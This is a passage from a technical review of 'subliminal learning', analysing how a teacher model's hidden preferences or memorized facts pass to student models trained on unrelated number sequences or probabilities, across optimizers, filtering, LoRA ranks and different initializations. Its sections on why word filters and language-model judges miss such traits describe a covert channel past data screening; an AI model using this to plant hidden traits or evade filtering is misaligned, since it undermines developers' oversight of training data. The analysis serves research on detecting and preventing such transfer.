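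*Dataset distillation for memorized data* tested arbitrary associations. A GPT-2 teacher memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired at random with one of 1,000 classes. Students learned from the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences, and the researchers tested them on the rest. Students that saw 20 percent of the sequences chose the correct class for 21.3 percent of the others, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing. Accuracy on the unseen sequences was 52.4 percent for students that saw 50 percent and 65.2 percent for students that saw 80 percent.

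Those students recovered specific associations that they had never seen, but their training data were related to those associations. The public inputs were the same kind of sequence, and the probabilities covered the same 1,000 classes. In smaller networks, the students were less accurate when the researchers deleted either a class or the smallest values from the probabilities. The researchers suspect that passing on only the most likely classes, a common practice, could prevent this kind of transfer. A teacher that continues number sequences would give the words of a memorized fact very little probability, so a student trained on only the top 32 tokens would probably never see those words.

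The linear argument applies to facts as well as preferences. If the teacher learned a password in one gradient step, the student's loss on the password should fall or stay the same, to first order. But the same percentage fall in loss can affect behaviour very differently. An 80 percent fall in the loss (the negative log-probability) raises the probability of a single word from 3 percent to about 50 percent. For a ten-digit number whose digits each start at 10 percent, the same fall raises the probability of sampling the whole number to only 1 percent.

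A good test would therefore measure the probability the student assigns to the fact, not only whether it can recite it. Researchers could fine-tune several teachers on different passwords of the same length, train a separate student on unrelated text from each teacher, and check whether every student gives its own teacher's password a higher probability than the other passwords. This comparison would separate knowledge of the password from a general tendency to produce passwords, which a student could acquire just as it learned the four-number format without the rule.

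## Many steps, large deltas, adaptive optimizers and filtered data

The theorem about imitation covers a student's first step. It assumes plain gradient descent, a small delta for the teacher and, for sampled text, a fair sample of the teacher's outputs. In practice, students take hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with the Adam optimizer, and often learn from filtered text.

### The Jacobian after the first step

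When the student has moved by δₖ, its remaining gap to the teacher is r = τ − δₖ. If r is small enough for a Taylor expansion around the current weights, the next step is approximately ηJₖᵀJₖr, where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the public outputs at those weights. The inner product of this step with r is η‖Jₖr‖², which can't be negative. The Jacobian can therefore change a great deal during training without turning the student away from the teacher, as long as the expansion stays accurate across the remaining gap.

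A changing Jacobian affects where the student ends up, and can leave it closer to the teacher or farther away than a fixed one would. With a fixed Jacobian, the student recovers only the visible part of the teacher's delta. Suppose the small model f(x) = a·b·x starts at (a, b) = (2, 3), the only public input is x = 1, and the student takes many small steps. A teacher at (3, 4) outputs 12. As the student trains to match that output, its Jacobian turns from (3, 2) to about (3.84, 3.12), and it ends at about (3.12, 3.84). That is 0.20 from the teacher, compared with 0.28 if it had recovered only the visible part of the delta. A teacher at (4, 3) also outputs 12, so its student ends at the same place, but that is 1.21 from this second teacher, compared with 1.11 for the visible part.

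The effect on hidden behaviour is harder to predict. After the first step, the remaining gap is generally not a gradient step on the teacher's loss at the student's current weights, so moving toward the teacher need not lower that loss. Li, Ying and colleagues study this problem in their digit experiment, where the student matches auxiliary outputs on a noise image. They extend their one-step kernel formula to a teacher that took many steps, and the change in the student's logits on a digit image o becomes

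−ηγ ( MMᵀ Σ gₜ + M Σ Dₜᵀgₜ + M Σ Nₜᵀgₜ )

M is the cross-task kernel at the student's current weights, and gₜ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit logits at training step t.

1. The first sum covers the steps on which the teacher trained on image o itself. MMᵀ is still positive semi-definite, as in the one-step formula.
2. The second sum covers the same steps and corrects for the changing Jacobian. Dₜ is the kernel computed with the teacher's digit Jacobian at step t, minus M.
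3. The third sum covers the teacher's steps on all other images, and Nₜ is the kernel for the image at step t.

Li, Ying and colleagues argue that the first term accumulates over training, while the other two act as zero-mean noise. Their measurements are consistent with this. The student's digit logits moved noisily but persistently in the direction that lowers the digit loss. They barely moved in that direction when the student had different starting weights.

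But the assumption that this noise averages out looks doubtful. In the example with task inputs A and B, the teacher's training on B lowered the student's output on A through a kernel entry of −2. In a linearized model that entry is the same at every step, so longer training doesn't cancel its effect.

The third term must also contribute much of the useful signal. If the teacher never trained on image o, the first two sums are empty, so everything the student learns about o comes through the third. Students in this kind of experiment do well on test images that their teachers never saw, probably because other images of the same digit have similar gradients and push the student in a helpful direction.

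The formula also omits a term, because it uses the teacher's whole delta at every step. The student's actual step depends on what remains of the delta. The omitted term is zero at the start and grows until it cancels the others, which stops the student once its auxiliary outputs match the teacher's.

### A weak alignment that lasts

Kitkana and Arora measured directly whether the matching loss and the teacher's loss stay aligned. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units, ten digit outputs and three auxiliary outputs. Students spent five epochs matching the teacher's auxiliary outputs on 60,000 noise images. During training, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the matching loss, which the student follows, with the gradient of the digit loss at the student's current weights. They computed the digit loss gradient on 10,000 images held out from the teacher's training.

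Over 100 random seeds, the students reached an average accuracy of 55.3 percent on test digits, with individual runs ranging from 26 to 76 percent. The two gradients had a positive inner product on 78 percent of the steps. Their average cosine was 0.0075, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.6 degrees. In a network with about 270,000 weights, like this one, the cosine between two random directions would typically be about 0.002 in magnitude and positive half the time. The alignment was strongest early in training, when the digit loss also fell fastest.

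To test whether this slight alignment causes the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the inner product was positive, they subtracted the component of the matching gradient along the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10.1 percent, which is chance, but the students matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. At the average cosine, the subtraction reduces a step's first-order effect on the matching loss by less than 0.01 percent.

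Part of this result follows from the design. A step perpendicular to the digit gradient can't lower the digit loss to first order, so only curvature could have taught these students to read digits. The experiment shows that it did not, and that a student can imitate the auxiliary outputs without learning the hidden task. But the test was also biased against learning, because Kitkana and Arora removed the components that helped digit learning and kept the ones that hurt it. This probably contributed to the marked rise in the digit loss. A fairer version would remove both. They also trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient, so the steps were not exactly perpendicular to the digit gradient.

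Weakening the alignment temporarily had much less effect. Liminal training, a defence that had suppressed transfer in small language models, penalizes the student for departing from the starting network's outputs. The penalty stays at full strength during the first epoch, then declines gradually to zero. In the digit experiment, liminal training reduced the early alignment but lowered final accuracy only from 55.3 to 49.0 percent. The digit loss fell slowly at first, then faster as the penalty faded. The fixed-Jacobian solution suggests the same outcome, because in that solution the student's final position depends on which outputs it ends up matching, so a delay makes no difference if training lasts long enough.

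### When the teacher's delta is too large

In the small model, the student's first step went toward a teacher with the delta (−0.1, 0.2) but away from one with the delta (−1, 2). For any delta s·(−1, 2), the public output changes by s − 2s², and the student's first step is proportional to this change. The student's movement along the delta therefore grows until s = 0.25, then shrinks, and reverses when s exceeds 0.5.

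Zhang and Chen found a similar rise and fall in networks that learned digits through auxiliary outputs. They varied the teacher's learning rate and kept the number of epochs fixed for both teacher and student. At low rates the delta was small and the teacher classified digits poorly, so the student had little to learn from it. As the rate increased, the student's accuracy rose with the teacher's, then fell once the delta became very large. By then the student's accuracy was also a smaller fraction of the teacher's. The same thing happened in a simulated quantum network. Zhang and Chen attribute the fall to the linear approximation around the shared start breaking down.

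That explanation is plausible, but the sweep changed more than the length of the delta. Changing the learning rate also changes the delta's direction, and a student trained for a fixed number of epochs may stop before it has covered a longer distance. Researchers could test the effect of length more cleanly with task arithmetic, by multiplying one teacher's delta by several coefficients and training a student on each resulting network until the student's loss stops falling.

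A long delta is not a problem in itself. Zhang and Chen also made their networks larger, which lengthened the deltas mainly because there were more weights to change. Students still kept nearly all of the teacher's accuracy, except in the narrowest classical network, where the teacher was weak. In the quantum networks, students kept between 95 and 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy as the depth grew from two to six blocks.

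A stronger trait in the teacher doesn't guarantee more transfer. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to prefer bears, using synthetic documents in which people love bears most. Moving the statements of preference from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened the transfer. How a teacher learns a trait evidently affects how much of the trait shows in its unrelated outputs.

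### How Adam can reverse the student's direction

Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. This rescaling can move a student's weights away from its teacher's.

Suppose the only public output has the gradient (1, −1) and the teacher's delta is (2, 1), which raises the output by 2 − 1 = 1. With a learning rate of 1, plain gradient descent moves the student by (1, −1), a step whose inner product with the delta is 1. If the optimizer instead multiplies the first weight's step by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged, the student moves by (0.1, −1) and the inner product is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The student's output still rises by 1.1, close to the teacher's increase of 1, but its weights move away from the teacher's.

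The teacher's loss can still fall. The following derivation, which is not an experimental result, assumes that teacher and student share one fixed rescaling and that the teacher takes a single step. P is the diagonal matrix of the scales, which are all positive, and R is the teacher's loss.

1. The teacher's delta is τ = −γP∇R, so ∇R = −P⁻¹τ/γ.
2. The student's step is δ ≈ ηPJᵀJτ.
3. To first order, the step changes the teacher's loss by ∇R · δ ≈ −(η/γ)τᵀP⁻¹PJᵀJτ = −(η/γ)‖Jτ‖².

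P cancels out, and the result is the same as for plain gradient descent. In the example with γ = 1, the gradient of the teacher's loss must have been (−20, −1), so the student's step changes that loss by −2 + 1 = −1. If the teacher had instead reached (2, 1) by plain gradient descent, the gradient would have been (−2, −1), and the same student step would have raised the loss by 0.8.

Adam does not satisfy the assumption, because its scales depend on the gradients so far, and teacher and student train on different data. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by almost the same amount, and only the sign of each gradient matters. For a public gradient of (3, −1, −1) and a delta of (1, 1, 1), the student's first step is proportional to (1, −1, −1), which has a negative inner product with the delta. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why students trained with Adam acquire hidden behaviours.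 Kitkana and Arora measured the alignment of the gradients, not of Adam's rescaled steps, so their results only partly help explain this.

### Does plain gradient descent fail in language models?

The theorem covers plain gradient descent, but in the June 2026 experiments of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, the stochastic version (SGD) failed to transmit a preference, while Adam succeeded. SGD estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.

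They traced the failure to a small fraction of the LoRA weights whose gradients were far larger than the rest. These weights dominated every SGD step and obscured a weak but consistent signal from the teacher. To test this, they ran Adam for one epoch, recorded its scale for each weight, and used those fixed scales with SGD in a new run. In a further variant, they froze the tenth of the weights with the smallest scales, and therefore the largest gradients, and gave all other weights the same scale. The student still acquired the trait.

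That last variant counts against the paper's claim that adaptive scaling is essential. Every weight that moved shared one scale, so the student was in effect using plain SGD on the remaining 90 percent of the weights. It needed protection from a few dominant weights, and Adam is only one way to provide that.

The fixed-Jacobian solution may explain this. The learning rate has to stay below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so a few very responsive weights force a low rate on all the others. A direction with eigenvalue 0.01 needs about 3,500 steps to recover half of the teacher's component if the largest eigenvalue is 100, but about 35 if it is 1. The training loss can be low in both cases, because the slow directions contribute little to it.

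Other groups did get plain SGD to work, including Tang and colleagues in Pythia-160M. Nief and colleagues found that SGD and another optimizer, Muon, transferred preferences about as well as a standard version of Adam in Qwen2.5-7B. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed that the amount of data can determine the outcome. They kept the number of SGD steps at 4,500 and changed only how many distinct examples the student trained on. The table compares the results for Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA.

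| Experiment | Distinct examples | Passes through the data | Transfer with plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | 10,000 | 2 | No |
| Nief and colleagues | 10,000 | 3 | Yes, about as much as with Adam |
| Feng and colleagues | 10,000 | 30 | No |
| Feng and colleagues | 100,000 | about 3 | Yes |

An adaptive optimizer is therefore not necessary, although it helps when data are scarce. Adam succeeded on the 30-pass schedule where SGD failed. The result from Nief and colleagues remains the exception, because their students learned from only 10,000 examples. They also found that the strength of transfer depended mostly on the random seed used to generate the dataset and much less on the training seed. Some sets of 10,000 sequences may carry a clearer signal than others, but the difference could also come from the learning rate. The researchers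 who reported the failure say they could not reproduce the effect with another group's successful SGD settings.

### What filtering does to the average step

Filtering the teacher's text changes the student's average step. In the example with two tokens, the student gives the first token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gives it 55 percent. If a filter discards half of the samples that contain the first token, that token makes up 37.9 percent of the remaining data. Training on that data lowers the student's probability for the token and moves the student away from the teacher.

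But a student trained on filtered samples from the starting network would have moved even further in the same direction, because the filter leaves only 33.3 percent of first tokens in those samples. At learning rate 1, the difference between the two average steps is 0.046 and points toward the teacher. Without the filter, it is 0.050.

The same holds more generally. Let s(y) be the gradient of the log-probability of reply y at the shared start, and let C be the covariance of s over the starting network's filtered replies. A small teacher delta τ changes the average of s over the filtered replies by approximately Cτ. With learning rate η, the student's average step therefore differs by ηCτ from that of a control student trained on the starting network's filtered replies. The inner product of this difference with τ is ητᵀCτ, which can't be negative because it is the learning rate times a variance.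 The argument requires that the same fixed filter be applied to the teacher's replies and the starting network's. Experiments need such control students because the filter alone moves the weights.

A filter blocks the signal completely only if τᵀCτ is zero, meaning the delta no longer affects the relative probabilities of the remaining replies. Removing trait words is unlikely to achieve this. Tang and colleagues tested how much of a preference the frequencies of individual numbers can carry. They took number sequences from a model without the preference and replaced each number with a random draw that matched the frequencies of the biased teacher's first numbers. The new sequences kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia-160M models but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo-1B models, where the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more. A filter that accepts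 every valid number would let either kind of signal through.

Soft labels make filtering harder because the teacher's probabilities can contain the trait even when the text does not. Tang and colleagues screened the training text for animal words, but the biased teacher still ranked tokens related to its animal among its ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. They then trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position and excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss. Transfer dropped sharply, though some remained when the teacher and student came from the same model.

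Training on only the top few tokens is also a kind of filter. Tang and colleagues did not rescale the kept probabilities to sum to one, and with this loss a student raises the probabilities of its most likely tokens even if the teacher is identical to it. Training on a single token per position damaged general language ability so severely that they excluded those students. Transfer was greatest with 5 to 30 tokens, and higher than with the full vocabulary. Keeping fewer of the teacher's probabilities is therefore not a reliable way to stop preferences from transferring, even if it might keep a student from learning a specific fact.

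The teacher's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, changes the average too. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always output its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred better with more random sampling. They suspect the difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the few positions where its preference changes the next digit.

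Filters can also miss references to the trait. Feng and colleagues studied a setting called phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answers ordinary instructions. Rules and a language-model judge remove answers that refer to the preference, yet students still acquire it. Follow-up work they cite found that the filtered answers contain subtle traces of the preference, which human readers and language models can often identify. This kind of transfer may therefore come partly from meaning that the filter missed.

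Selection can produce a preference without a teacher that generates text. In logit-linear selection, researchers take an existing dataset of preferred and rejected responses and keep the pairs for which an instruction to love owls most increases the model's preference for the response already marked as better. Feng and colleagues confirmed that students trained on such pairs can acquire a preference for owls. Here the selection rule depends on the trait, so the bias from selection pushes the student toward it.

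### Sampling noise and repeated data

Even a fair sample contains noise, and training on it repeatedly does not remove that noise. Feng and colleagues trained students for 40 passes over the same 10,000 number sequences. Within a few passes, the students could reproduce their training data, and their predictions on new sequences stopped improving. Their preference for cats kept rising slowly, but in students with high-rank LoRA, which can change the weights in more directions, it stayed well below the level produced by two passes over 25,800 distinct sequences.

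The number of trainable directions affects how much data a student needs to pick up its teacher's preference. With 25,800 sequences, a student trained with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favourite animal in 87 percent of answers, while a fully fine-tuned student did so in 3 percent. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the preference strongly.

These results largely refute Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They had concluded this partly because transfer peaked at a middle rank and disappeared with full fine-tuning. But they had used the same learning rate for every rank, and it was too low for the smallest ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest ranks transferred most. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest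 transfer in each case, so their figures show how strong transfer can be rather than what a typical developer would see.

Penalizing large LoRA weights had a similar effect to using a low rank. With 10,000 sequences, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference without a penalty, but with a well-chosen one it did at least about as well as an unpenalized rank-8 student. Feng and colleagues infer that restricting the student favours simple solutions, and that a preference for an animal is a simpler way to fit the data than memorizing thousands of sequences.

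Sampling noise is a related explanation. In the linearized model, the error that a student eventually fits is largest in directions that barely affect the public outputs. A low rank leaves fewer such directions to fit, and a penalty limits the student's movement most in those that remain. Using more distinct examples reduces the error itself.

The two explanations make different predictions for students that learn from the teacher's full probabilities. These soft labels contain no sampling noise, so a repeated text gives the correct target every time. Tang and colleagues found that a few hundred distinct texts with soft labels, each reused many times, produced about 90 percent as much transfer as 20,000 texts. This fits the noise explanation, although their models and teachers differed from those of Feng and colleagues. Training students of different ranks on one teacher's full probabilities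 would be a more direct test. If sampling noise is the main reason high-rank students need so much data, most of their disadvantage should disappear.

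## Transfer between models with different starting weights

The theorem by Cloud and colleagues assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, but a student may not need this to acquire a hidden behaviour. Researchers discussing this question often use the term "shared initialization", which can mean either the same weights just before fine-tuning, as the theorem requires, or the same random weights before pretraining.

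In small digit networks, the teacher learns digits directly from random weights and the student starts from a copy of them, so sharing random initial weights is the same as sharing the weights from which fine-tuning starts. This isn't true of language models, because their weights can diverge during pretraining even when the data order is the same. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from the same random weights, on the same data in the same order, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the hardware adds up gradients, and the small numerical differences can accumulate over 143,000 training steps. Transfer between the original and the retrained model was only about as strong as between models that had the same random weights but saw the data in different orders.

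### Digit students that share only the output layers

In May 2026, Brockers and colleagues showed that a student network can learn to recognize digits from a teacher with different starting weights. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, a digit output layer and an auxiliary output layer. They gave the student new random weights in one or both hidden layers but kept the teacher's starting weights in both output layers. These students learned less efficiently, but with enough auxiliary outputs they still learned the task. Students also learned when they had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, or when they were convolutional networks of about the same size.

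Movement along the teacher's delta can't explain these results. A convolutional student has no weights that correspond to the entries of the teacher's delta, so the question of whether it moves in that direction has no meaning. The explanation that Brockers and colleagues offer concerns the features in the last hidden layer instead:

1. Both networks use the same auxiliary layer W_h. When the student matches the teacher's auxiliary outputs on an image, its features match the teacher's in every direction that W_h can detect.
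2. The teacher learned digits by shifting the features of each image toward the weights that the digit output layer uses for the correct digit. Part of this shift lies in the directions that W_h can detect.
3. The student reproduces that part, and the shared digit output layer turns it into a higher score for the correct digit.

For example, suppose there are two features and the auxiliary output equals the first one. Suppose also that the score for the digit 7 has weights (0.6, 0.8). The teacher shifts the features of a 7 by (0.6, 0.8), which raises the score by 1. The student recovers only (0.6, 0), which raises it by 0.36. If the student's own digit layer had the weights (−0.6, 0.8), the student's shift would lower the score by 0.36.

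With m random auxiliary outputs and d features, the student recovers on average about m/d of the increase in the score. That is 4 percent for 10 outputs and 256 features, and 20 percent for 50 outputs. A small increase can be enough to change the prediction, because the prediction depends only on which score is highest, but the features the student didn't match add noise.

The student matches the teacher on noise images, so the explanation also requires the match to carry over to digits. Brockers and colleagues assume that it does if the two networks are similarly expressive. In their experiments, students with a very narrow first hidden layer learned little, and so did most students with a very wide one. They attribute the wide students' failure to overfitting the noise. But every batch contained new noise, so the students could not memorize a fixed set of images. The training settings may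 also have suited 256 units better than 4,096.

### Why a different start can still block transfer

In the experiment by Li, Ying and colleagues, the student that stayed at chance had new hidden and output layers. Brockers and colleagues replaced the parts separately and showed which replacements matter.

| Hidden layers | Auxiliary output layer | Digit output layer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Shared | Approaches the teacher's accuracy with enough auxiliary outputs |
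| New | Shared | Shared | Learns, but needs more auxiliary outputs |
| Shared | New | Shared | Learns much less |
| New | New | Shared | Should not learn, according to their theory |
| Shared | Shared | New | Stays at chance |

Students with a new random digit layer provably can't beat chance on average, because such a layer is equally likely to attach the ten labels in any order. A single student can still exceed 20 percent if the random order happens to put a few labels in the right place. One successful student is therefore weak evidence of transfer when the output layers differ.

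A new auxiliary layer reduces transfer less than new hidden layers do, because training moves the student's auxiliary layer toward the teacher's. If the hidden layers started with the same weights, the student's features on noise still resemble the teacher's, so the auxiliary layer that best reproduces the teacher's outputs from those features is close to the teacher's own. If the student's hidden layers are new, its features don't resemble the teacher's, and it learns an arbitrarily rotated version of the teacher's features.

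Partly mismatched starting weights reduce the alignment between the teacher's and student's hidden-layer updates. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary layer and derived an upper bound on the average alignment that remains. For small noise, the bound is the original cosine divided by √(1 + r²), where r is the size of the noise relative to the layer's weights. Noise half as large as the weights would leave at most 89 percent of the original cosine. Alignment in the first hidden layer stayed close to this bound, but alignment in the second fell faster.

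Transfer can also fail when the teacher and student start from identical weights. When Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer toward 10,000 units, the teacher remained accurate but the student's accuracy collapsed. The useful part of the auxiliary layer's gradient grows in proportion to the number of noise images N, while its random part grows in proportion to √(dN). In a very wide layer, the random part can therefore turn the auxiliary weights away from the teacher's. Freezing the auxiliary layer greatly slowed the collapse.

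A language model has one vocabulary layer that produces the scores for all tokens. Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens could serve as the auxiliary outputs and animal tokens as the digit outputs, but they did not test this. Independently pretrained models have different vocabulary layers, so the condition appears to fail.

The student's and teacher's vocabulary layers need not be identical. Suppose the student's vocabulary layer equals the teacher's multiplied by an invertible matrix A. A student whose features are A⁻¹ times the teacher's then gives every token the same score as the teacher does. The important condition is that number tokens and animal tokens are related to each other in the same way in both models. Brockers and colleagues cite evidence that models from one family often have similar relative orientations between tokens, which would approximately meet this weaker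 condition.

### Pythia, OLMo and the exceedance test

Tang and colleagues tested many combinations of teacher and student language models. They fine-tuned teachers to complete prompts such as "My favorite animal is the" with a particular animal, then trained each student on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher. They measured the probability that the student named that animal on 50 new prompts. They trained each control student with the same settings, but on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning.

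For every pair of models, they combined ten teachers with 30 to 56 student settings. Often only a minority of the combinations produced any transfer, so an average could hide it. They therefore used an exceedance test:

1. For each pair of models and each animal, they found the highest probability that any control student reached with any settings.
2. They counted the students of biased teachers that beat this value. Each of these is an exceedance.
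3. Among the runs with the same pair and the same student settings, they picked one at random and relabelled it as the control. They did this for all groups, recounted the exceedances, and repeated the procedure 20,000 times.

If the teacher's fine-tuning made no difference, the real count would be similar to the shuffled ones. For Pythia models that shared neither random weights nor data order, the real count was 5,010, while 95 percent of the shuffled counts were no higher than 586. Every condition in the table had the smallest p-value that 20,000 shuffles allow. The gains are in percentage points over the matched control and include only the exceeding runs.

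| Teacher and student | Runs that exceed | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: neither shared | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same random weights, different corpus | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
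| OLMo: different random weights, same corpus | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: neither shared | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's requirement of shared starting weights, and their medians are by far the highest. The medians exclude failed runs, which were far more common when the models differed, so the true gap is even larger. Transfer still occurs without shared starting weights, including between models of different sizes and architectures.

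The smallest gains warrant some caution because the fine-tuned teachers usually stopped early, and the exceedance test would also detect a consistent effect of shorter replies. Among 102 teachers that preferred dogs, the median teacher wrote about two numbers per reply, whereas the original Pythia-160M wrote about 13 before reaching the length limit. Where transfer between different models was large enough to check, it was specific to the teacher's animal. The probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, and no other animal gained more than 0.1 points. A gain of 0.8 points is harder to interpret, although it is large relative to the original models' probabilities for these animals, which were between about 0.1 and 1.2 percent.

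Sharing the random weights clearly helped in Pythia. When Tang and colleagues compared all runs instead of only the exceeding ones, transfer was stronger between models with the same random weights and different data orders than in the two conditions with different random weights. They detected no such advantage in OLMo, but the two tests differed. The Pythia models with shared random weights read the same text in a different order, while the OLMo models read different text, which may have removed the advantage.

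Tang and colleagues also found a problem with three published Pythia models that other researchers might use to study this question. The models were supposed to have different random weights from the original, but in their checkpoints, the weights had changed after the first step to exact copies of the original's. Tang and colleagues therefore had to train their own models with different random weights and the original data order.

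Soft labels seem to make a shared start much less important. In a comparison of Pythia models, every student trained on the teacher's full probabilities gained some of the teacher's preference for bears, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage at the end of training. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. But these probabilities included the teacher's probability for "bear" itself, so the student could learn the preference directly. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss eliminated almost all transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, but it did not have this effect between copies of one model.

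How much transfers also depends on the teacher and the student. Tang and colleagues trained students from 13 checkpoints of one pretraining run on numbers from teachers at each of the same checkpoints. Teachers from step 85,000 gave later students a stronger preference than they gave students from step 85,000, which would not be expected if a shared start were the main influence. Multiplying one factor for the teacher's checkpoint by one for the student's, and correcting for how close the checkpoints were, explained about 95 to 98 percent of the variation. Weak transfer between two models may therefore come from a poor teacher or an unresponsive student rather than from their different starts.

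### What number frequencies carry

A preference might transfer between models more easily if the signal carrying it is simple. Much of the signal in Pythia is simple, since artificial sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies preserved 40 to 92 percent of same-model transfer, compared with 5 to 36 percent in OLMo.

The Pythia figures probably overstate how much of the original signal the frequencies contain. At the end of pretraining, the teachers wrote little more than one number per reply, while the artificial sequences contained about ten, which gave the student more draws from the same distribution. For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, the artificial sequences kept 62 percent of the transfer, compared with 29 percent when Tang and colleagues cut them to one number each.

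Transfer also depends on which numbers the teacher repeats unusually often, not just on the fact that it repeats a few. In another test, Tang and colleagues kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to different numbers with the same number of digits. Transfer fell almost to the level of the controls in five of six comparisons.

By contrast, Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that shuffling a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers across all its replies sharply reduced transfer, even though it preserved the numbers' frequencies. Tang and colleagues conclude that models differ in how much of the signal lies in these frequencies and how much in the structure of the sequences. Their OLMo results support this, although the OLMo experiments used a different animal and different training settings from the Pythia experiments.

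These results are compatible with the first-order argument. When a number becomes more frequent in the teacher's text, the delta has usually raised its log-probability, so training on that number still tends to move a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher. It is less clear whether frequencies also transfer preferences between independently pretrained models, because the student and teacher in these experiments always came from the same pretraining run.

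### A first-order condition for different models

The tangent-space account can allow transfer between different models if we consider how the student's behaviour changes instead of whether its weights move along the delta. The argument below is a derivation, not an experimental result. Let z be a reply that expresses the preference, such as naming the cat, and let y be a number sequence. For each model, let k(y, z) be the inner product of the gradients of its log-probabilities for y and z, taken at its own starting weights. Write k_T for the teacher's k and k_S for the student's.

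1. The teacher takes one gradient step on z with learning rate γ. This changes its log-probability of y by about γk_T(y, z).
2. A student trains on the teacher's number sequences, and a control student trains on sequences from the teacher's base model. With learning rate η, their average first steps differ by about ηγE[k_T(y, z)s_S(y)]. Here s_S(y) is the student's gradient for the log-probability of y, and E averages over the base model's sequences.
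3. To first order, this difference changes the student's log-probability of z by ηγE[k_T(y, z)k_S(y, z)].

If the two models have the same starting weights, their kernels are equal, so the result is an average of squares and can't be negative. If their starting weights differ, the result is positive when the kernels tend to agree, meaning that number sequences that favour the cat in one model also tend to favour it in the other. The models can have different architectures and numbers of weights.

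The same reasoning applies to the digit networks, where the output layers are part of the kernels. If teacher and student have independent random output layers, agreements and disagreements between their kernels cancel on average. Shared output layers can make the kernels agree even when the hidden layers differ. The weak transfer between different language models could come from weakly correlated kernels, but Tang and colleagues did not measure the kernels.

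### Explanations from activations and data

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* explains subliminal learning through activations instead of weights. The teacher's system prompt shifts its activations by an average vector v_T, and fine-tuning shifts the student's by an average vector v_S. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4b, the two vectors became closely aligned during training. Removing v_T from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers almost completely prevented the trait from transferring.

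If both shifts come from small weight changes, this explanation and the tangent-space account describe the same movement. Let A be the Jacobian of the activations with respect to the weights, averaged over the prompts. If the teacher's weights change by τ and the student's by δ, then v_T ≈ Aτ and v_S ≈ Aδ. A student that recovers all of τ must therefore also acquire the teacher's vector.

Partial recovery does not guarantee that an activation shifts in the same direction in the teacher and the student. In the two-weight example, an activation equal to w₂ − w₁ would rise in the teacher and fall in the student. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that v_T and v_S align, so their observed alignment is additional evidence. Aligned vectors also do not prove that the weights moved in similar directions, because many weight changes produce the same average shift in activations.

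A first-order argument again explains how the student learns the vector. The researchers compared gradients on the teacher's numbers with gradients on numbers from an unbiased model, and found a small, consistent difference in the direction of v_T. The steering-vector account covers teachers with a system prompt, which have no delta, but it still relies on gradients to explain the student's learning. The conference abstract states that a single vector mediates subliminal learning, but the longer paper says "primarily mediated". The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because undoing the student's shift along v_S removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour, but not all.

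The paper also gives a reason why transfer between models should fail. Adding a trait vector to a model causes some output changes related to the trait's meaning and others specific to that model. Filtering removes the changes related to meaning, so the remaining numbers should pass the trait only to a student that represents it in the same way. In a test with ten traits, adding a model's own trait vector made it better at predicting its biased outputs, but adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting number sequences from Qwen.

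Hadley and Gultepe also describe subliminal learning as non-semantic distillation. This description doesn't replace the tangent-space account, which treats the model-specific changes as part of how the delta affects the public outputs. It fits the large drop in transfer between different Pythia models, but it is too strong to say that subliminal learning does not transfer between models. Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between Pythia and OLMo, which can't share a steering vector directly because their activations have different sizes.

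*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali et al., 2026) proposes a more general mechanism called log-linearity. In a log-linear model, an instruction changes the log-probability of a reply by the inner product of a vector for the instruction and a vector for the reply. The first-order formula has the same form, with the delta as the instruction's vector and the gradient of the reply's log-probability as the reply's vector. The two accounts therefore agree, for small weight changes, on how a preference shows up in data.

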